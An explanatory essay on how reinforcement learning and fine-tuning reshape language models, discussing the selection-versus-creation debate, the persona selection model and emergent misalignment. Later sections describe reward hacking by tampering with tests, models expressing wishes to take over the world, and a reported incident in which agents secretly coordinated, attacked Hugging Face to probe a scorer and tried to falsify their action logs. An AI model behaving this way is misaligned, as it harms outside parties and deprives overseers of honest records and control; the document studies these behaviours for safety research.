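Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to the whole response, the product of its next-token probabilities. A model that matches the frequencies in the examples still has the lowest loss. If 30% of the example responses to a certain kind of question are refusals, the model with the lowest loss refuses such questions 30% of the time, even if answering is always better.

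In reinforcement learning, the model generates the responses and a program gives each one a number, the reward $r(x,y)$. Training tries to raise the average reward, using the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The policy gradient used in reinforcement learning is close to the gradient for supervised fine-tuning, but it averages over the model's own responses and weights each one by its reward. The model therefore no longer has to match how often each response appears in the training data. If declining gets a reward of 0.5 and answering gets 0.6, always answering gives the highest average reward.

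In reinforcement learning, unlike in pretraining on a fixed dataset, the model's outputs affect what training rewards. When an agent completes a task in a hundred steps, reinforcement learning makes its early actions more likely as well as its last one, including actions that helped only because they changed what happened later. It therefore rewards the agent for steering events, but as Turner argued, it doesn't follow that the network aims at reward.

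In reinforcement learning from human preferences, the rewards come from a second model. People read pairs of responses and pick the better one, and developers fit a reward model to their choices, usually with

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

A response that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher should win 88%. The language model then trains on these scores, including any mistakes in them. If the people who compared the responses slightly preferred longer answers, padding an answer will earn a higher reward.

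Some tasks need no human judges because a program can check the answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a response typically gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct or its code passes every test, and 0 otherwise. GRPO, a popular algorithm, samples a group of responses to each prompt, then raises the probability of those that scored above the group's average. If every response in the group fails, they all have the same score and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

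### How far selection can go

Many recipes subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, or from whichever model the reinforcement learning started with. If $\pi_0$ is that starting model, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible $\pi$ has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

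$Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the optimum, substitute it into the objective, which becomes

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi=\pi^*$. So the ideal result of this training is the starting model with every response reweighted by its reward.

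Reweighting can change behaviour almost completely. Suppose a base model does something 1% of the time, doing it earns one more point of reward than anything else, and the penalty $\beta$ is 0.1. The odds start at 1 to 99, and training multiplies them by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. They become about 222 to 1, so the trained model does it 99.6% of the time. The table gives the result for other starting probabilities and penalties.

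| Probability in the starting model | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.7% | 99.6% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 69% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0003% | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 10 billion | close to 0 | 0.0002% | 4.6% |

Even if later training only selects among existing behaviours, the base model's usual behaviour can be a very poor guide to the final model's. The behaviour that dominates after training may have been so rare in the base model that someone could watch for an afternoon without seeing it.

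Training may not reach the optimum that the formula describes, because it can reinforce only responses that the model samples. If a behaviour has a probability of one in 10 billion, a run that samples a million responses has about a 0.01% chance of producing it, whatever its probability at the optimum. Some recipes also have no penalty. For example, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) leaves it out of its main comparison of algorithms so as not to hold back learning. Without the penalty, how far a model moves depends on what it samples and how long it trains.

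### Does the base model already have the skill?

Yue and colleagues give the best-known evidence that reinforcement learning mostly selects. They compared models before and after RLVR by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt has a

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

chance of solving it within $k$ attempts. At a 2% success rate, that is 92% for 128 attempts.

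The mathematics tests compared base models with versions that had been trained further. The base models were from the Qwen2.5 family, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, plus an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The further-trained versions always did better on the first attempt. As the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its further-trained version when both had 128 attempts at each problem. Tests of programming and of reasoning about images showed the same pattern, although the starting models in those tests had usually been fine-tuned to some extent.

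Given enough attempts per problem, a base model can solve more problems than its trained version if training concentrates success on fewer problems. Suppose the base model has a 2% chance on every problem, and the trained model has a 90% chance on half of them and none on the rest. The trained model solves 45% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 2% for the base model, but within 128 attempts it solves only 50%, compared with 92%. Yue and colleagues saw this kind of narrowing during training. In one run, first-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

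A model that tries a mathematics problem 128 times may reach the right answer by accident. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read through the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved on a test of school mathematics. The base model had produced at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On much harder competition problems, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6 respectively. Guessing probably doesn't explain the programming results either, since a random program rarely passes a full set of tests.

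The researchers draw the stronger conclusion that the reasoning of the trained models was already present in the base models. They base this partly on the finding that the base model gave low perplexity to the trained model's solutions, about as low as to its own most typical ones. This is weak evidence because it comes from 16 responses to each of two problems. The results on repeated attempts are much better evidence, but they cover fairly short training runs on public datasets. The researchers leave open whether a model trained for longer could eventually surpass the base model.

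The comparison also depends on how many attempts a model can take and still count as having a skill. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even choosing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. Few users make 128 attempts or could tell which one was right. For them, a system whose success rate on the first attempt rises from 2% to 45% has gained a skill, whatever its base model could have done with more attempts.

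In the same study, supervised fine-tuning on a better model's solutions clearly widened the range of problems a model could solve, while reinforcement learning did not clearly do so. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained to match long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Those solutions supplied reasoning that the smaller model rarely or never sampled without this training.

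### Assembling new skills

Researchers on the other side of the dispute look for problems that the starting model never solves. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build factories that sort robots by a pattern of colours. They invented a programming language for the solutions so that no model could have seen these solutions in its training text. On one family of puzzles, a fine-tuned four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0% even with 128 attempts.

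Ordinary RLVR failed, as expected, because no response ever earned a reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. Performance improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. But when they switched back to all-or-nothing rewards after a warm-up with partial credit, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 steps and then improved suddenly. By the end it solved all the test puzzles.

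This result is hard to describe as making a common behaviour a little more common. However, zero successes in 128 attempts doesn't mean a probability of zero. If the team made 128 attempts at each of its 100 test puzzles, and every puzzle was equally hard, a success rate of up to about 0.02% would be consistent with no successes. The warm-up also gave the model information about which failed programs were nearly right, which an all-or-nothing score doesn't provide. Each step towards a solution may have changed only the probabilities of programs the model could already sample, even if it at first had almost no chance of sampling the solution itself.

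Sun and colleagues used a different task, programs that simulate bouncing balls, to test how far newly learned skills transfer. Trained models coped with harder versions and with new combinations of familiar elements, but mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution. Sun and colleagues also cite ProRL, a prolonged reinforcement learning method from Liu and others (2025), which improved results on letter puzzles that the base model did badly on. They consider this evidence less clean because ProRL's large and varied training data make it hard to tell how the model found new strategies.

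Whether the model already has the parts of the skill explains some of the disagreement. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compared models that had learned the components of a task with a model that had already memorised the combined task. After reinforcement learning, the models that had learned the components did much better than before, even at 512 attempts, so training had apparently produced combinations that they hardly ever sampled before. For the model that had memorised the combined task, the gap between its results before and after training closed as attempts increased, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments.

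Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. Qu taught three small models both operations separately, then gave some copies 100 examples of problems that combined them. Every model could do each operation alone almost perfectly. Qu then trained them all with identical reinforcement learning on the combined problems.

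| Model | Examples of combinations | One attempt, before and after | 64 attempts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 100 | 6% → 45% | 18% → 48% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 0 | 0% → 48% | 0% → 50% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 100 | 55% → 98% | 63% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
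| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 100 | 5% → 31% | 7% → 32% |

The two Qwen models knew the parts but learned nothing until examples had made some complete solutions likely enough to sample. Gemma learned without such examples, apparently because it could already solve a few of the problems. Qu found that before training, it had solved 6 of its 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts.

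After 100 examples, reinforcement learning also raised the share of problems solved within 64 attempts, which we would not expect from Yue and colleagues' account. With 300 examples, Qwen3 already solved 75% of problems on the first attempt and 89% within 64, and reinforcement learning raised these to 99% and 100%. Improvement looks more like selection as a model gets closer to mastering a task.

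Qu's explanation in terms of component skills is less certain. Some models never practised the second operation alone, and still couldn't do it alone after seeing 300 combined problems. Yet they solved a few combined problems, and reinforcement learning raised their first-attempt accuracy to between 17% and 40%. Qu accepts that measuring the component skills has not been shown to predict anything beyond the rate of complete successes. The experiments also used toy problems and small models.

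A reinforcement learning method that learns only from a model's own outputs can't amplify a response with zero probability, a point cited in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). This theoretical limit on what reinforcement learning can create has little force for language models, because their output formula gives every token a probability above zero. In practice, the limit is how many responses a developer has the resources to sample.

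*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning can help create capabilities, but argues that a reward alone only changes how likely a model is to produce behaviours already within its reach. New abilities, it argues, come from whatever extends that reach, such as search, interaction with an environment or new information. The partial credit in the Manufactoria experiment fits this description. But the distinction matters less for predicting how a finished system will behave, since developers of agents routinely use rewards and interaction together.

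This also helps explain why pretraining loss is a weak guide to a model after fine-tuning. Suppose one base model writes a particular 500-token solution with a probability of one in 1,000, and another with a probability of one in 100,000. Their losses on that solution differ by $\log(100)/500=0.009$ nats per token, and the solution is a tiny part of any test set. But in 10,000 attempts, the first model would produce about ten successes to learn from, and the second would probably produce none. *The Coverage Principle* (2025), a theoretical paper that Qu cites, reaches a similar conclusion about the probability that a base model gives to good responses.

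### Selecting a character

Later training might select characters as well as skills. Marks and colleagues call this the persona selection model. Each later training example acts as evidence about which of the characters that the network can already simulate is the assistant. If $c$ is a possible character, $x$ a prompt and $y$ the response that training reinforces, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(c\mid x,y)\;\propto\;P(c)\,P(y\mid x,c).$$

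Suppose training reinforces code with security holes that the user didn't ask for. The numbers here are invented, but they show how quickly such evidence could add up:

| Character | Probability at first | Chance of writing such code | After one example | After three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and competent | 97% | 1% | 45% | 0.04% |
| Careless | 2% | 30% | 28% | 20% |
| Malicious | 1% | 60% | 28% | 80% |

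A malicious programmer probably has other unpleasant habits, so the assistant should also become worse in conversations that have nothing to do with code.

Betley and others found this effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. As Marks and colleagues describe it, a model trained to answer simple coding requests with insecure code went on to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. Other kinds of behaviour can spread too. Training a model to use archaic bird names led it to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did for part of the nineteenth century.

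The most informative control uses the same insecure code but changes the prompt so that the user explicitly asks for it. The resulting model did not become broadly misaligned, so the code alone doesn't cause the misalignment. The persona selection model can explain this result. An honest programmer would also write insecure code for someone who wanted an example of it, so the code is no longer evidence of malice. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play instead of for bullying.

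A more mundane explanation may account for part of the difference. When the prompt asks for insecure code, the model already gives such code a high probability, so the loss is low and training changes the weights less. A smaller change would have less effect on any behaviour outside the training task. To separate the two explanations, researchers could match the runs on how far the weights or outputs moved, then compare how the models behave outside that task.

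Evidence from inside a network favours the character explanation. According to Marks and colleagues, Wang and others (2025) found an internal feature that strongly controlled emergent misalignment in versions of GPT-4o. Strengthening the feature made the model behave worse, and suppressing it made the model behave better. The feature was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, which suggests that fine-tuning had drawn on something the network learned by predicting such characters.

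Training a model on statements about an assistant can also change how it responds as that assistant. Berglund and others trained a model on many versions of the sentence that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, with no examples of it doing so. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German. A network that has learned a fact about a character can use that fact to write the character's lines. This result would be puzzling if training only strengthened the responses it had rewarded.

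### When a model learns to cheat

Reinforcement learning can produce the bad examples by itself. A program that checks code can usually test only a few cases, and a model may learn to pass by writing the expected answers into its code or interfering with the tests. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the developers didn't intend. Training reinforces it just as it reinforces a correct solution, because both receive a reward of 1.

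If the persona selection model is right, rewarding cheating should also make the assistant more like someone who cheats. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that models that had learned to hack the rewards of coding tasks also behaved badly in other settings. The models found these hacks themselves, and training made them common, whereas Betley and others supplied the bad examples in their experiment.

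One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers state in the training prompt that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable there, as in the control where users asked for insecure code. This changes what the cheating implies and may protect the assistant's character, but the model still practises the behaviour, so developers would do better to fix the tests where they can.

### New goals

The persona selection model would be incomplete if later training could also create goals that belong to no character, a possibility Marks and colleagues take seriously. AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself, so any goal-directedness it has can't come from characters in text. A language model could in principle acquire goal-directedness in the same way.

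Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect characters to remain dominant. First, if later training adds little that is new, most of the finished network comes from pretraining. Second, a network that can already simulate people pursuing goals can use that ability to act like a helpful assistant, and adapting the ability should be easier than building something separate. They compare this to evolution, which turned the forelimb of a common ancestor into arms, wings and flippers instead of starting afresh each time.

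The first reason depends on evidence about skills, which is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn ciphers that are rare in pretraining text, and another in which small models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch. They expect the argument to weaken as developers do more later training, though they didn't find the model a noticeably worse guide during 2025, when this training grew substantially.

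They also reject the strictest version of their view, in which fine-tuning only updates the probabilities of different characters. Researchers have found internal features that exist only in fine-tuned models, related to behaviours such as refusing requests. In one study these made up less than 1% of the features, but a count of features doesn't measure their influence. A single new feature that controls refusals could affect a great many conversations.

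Switching between characters could lead a system to deceive as well as to pursue engagement. Marks and colleagues give the example of a network that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about nothing after 2020. Developers train the network to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, and Bob would honestly say that he doesn't know. In the second case, the system as a whole would be reliably deceptive even though it never simulated a liar.

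### What the Hugging Face incident can't settle

An incident in July 2026 shows how persistently a system can pursue a goal after all these stages of training. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of AI agents separate tasks that tested their hacking ability. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, which they did over several days, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research.

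Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they began looking for ways to get a passing score anyway. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. When one approach failed, the agents tried others, and divided the work among themselves. Some gave up their own chance of a passing score to gather information for the rest. Agents also joined in even after recognising that the attack was outside their assignment.

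This is strongly goal-directed by the behavioural standard. Assuming that the agents' goal was to get a passing score predicts much of what they did, including how they responded to obstacles. The goal depended partly on the prompt, which set a task to complete. But the prompt didn't ask the agents to attack another company, and they kept pursuing the score long after the assigned task had become hopeless.

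Either account of later training can explain this, since the agents would have behaved in much the same way under both. Base models learn from a lot of text about hackers, people who cheat in tests and groups that cooperate against a common obstacle, and later training may have selected a very determined character of this kind. Alternatively, repeated reinforcement on difficult tasks may have built a new tendency to look for whatever produces a passing score.

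METR had the same difficulty explaining a small detail. The agents worked hard to find ways to falsify the record of their actions but seemed unconcerned that a scorer might read their reasoning. METR suggests that they may have learned this from reinforcement learning, because OpenAI tries not to train on a model's written reasoning. It adds that they may instead have got the idea from a paper about the test or from general knowledge of how scorers work. The record of what the agents did doesn't favour either explanation.

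The investigation's agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, and METR could not run the main model involved, an internal one that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. The investigation did not compare this model with the base model or with versions from earlier stages of training. We also can't use the counts to estimate how often such a model would behave this way on its own, because the agents influenced one another.

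METR separately called for investigations into the root causes of misbehaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the questions would include whether developers can trace misbehaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs, and whether it emerged suddenly. Researchers could investigate this by saving a copy of the model after each stage of training and giving every copy the same impossible tasks in a sealed simulation. If the behaviour first appeared after one stage, they could repeat that stage with its rewards changed, for instance by removing tasks on which cheating had been rewarded.

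The copies would have to include the base model, which would work from a log of earlier steps because it doesn't follow chat instructions reliably. Researchers should count failed attempts to leave the assigned task as well as successful ones. Otherwise, a base model too weak to break in anywhere would look well behaved. They would also need many runs, because a tendency that appears once in 1,000 runs of the base model could become the usual behaviour after reinforcement learning.

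That comparison would measure what later training added to one base model. To measure the contribution of pretraining as well, researchers would have to vary the pretraining text and the later training separately. Suppose they did this with four models and found the following rates of out-of-scope attacks (the numbers are invented):

| Pretraining text | Rewards that only honest work can earn | Rewards that cheating can earn |
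|---|---|---|
| Few stories of AIs that cheat | 1% | 5% |
| Many stories of AIs that cheat | 2% | 40% |

The stories add one percentage point to the attack rate if cheating can't earn rewards, and 35 if it can. Switching to rewards that cheating can earn adds 4 points without the stories and 38 with them. If the two causes interacted like this, there would be no correct way to split the effect between pretraining and later training, but developers would know that changing either one could prevent most of the attacks.
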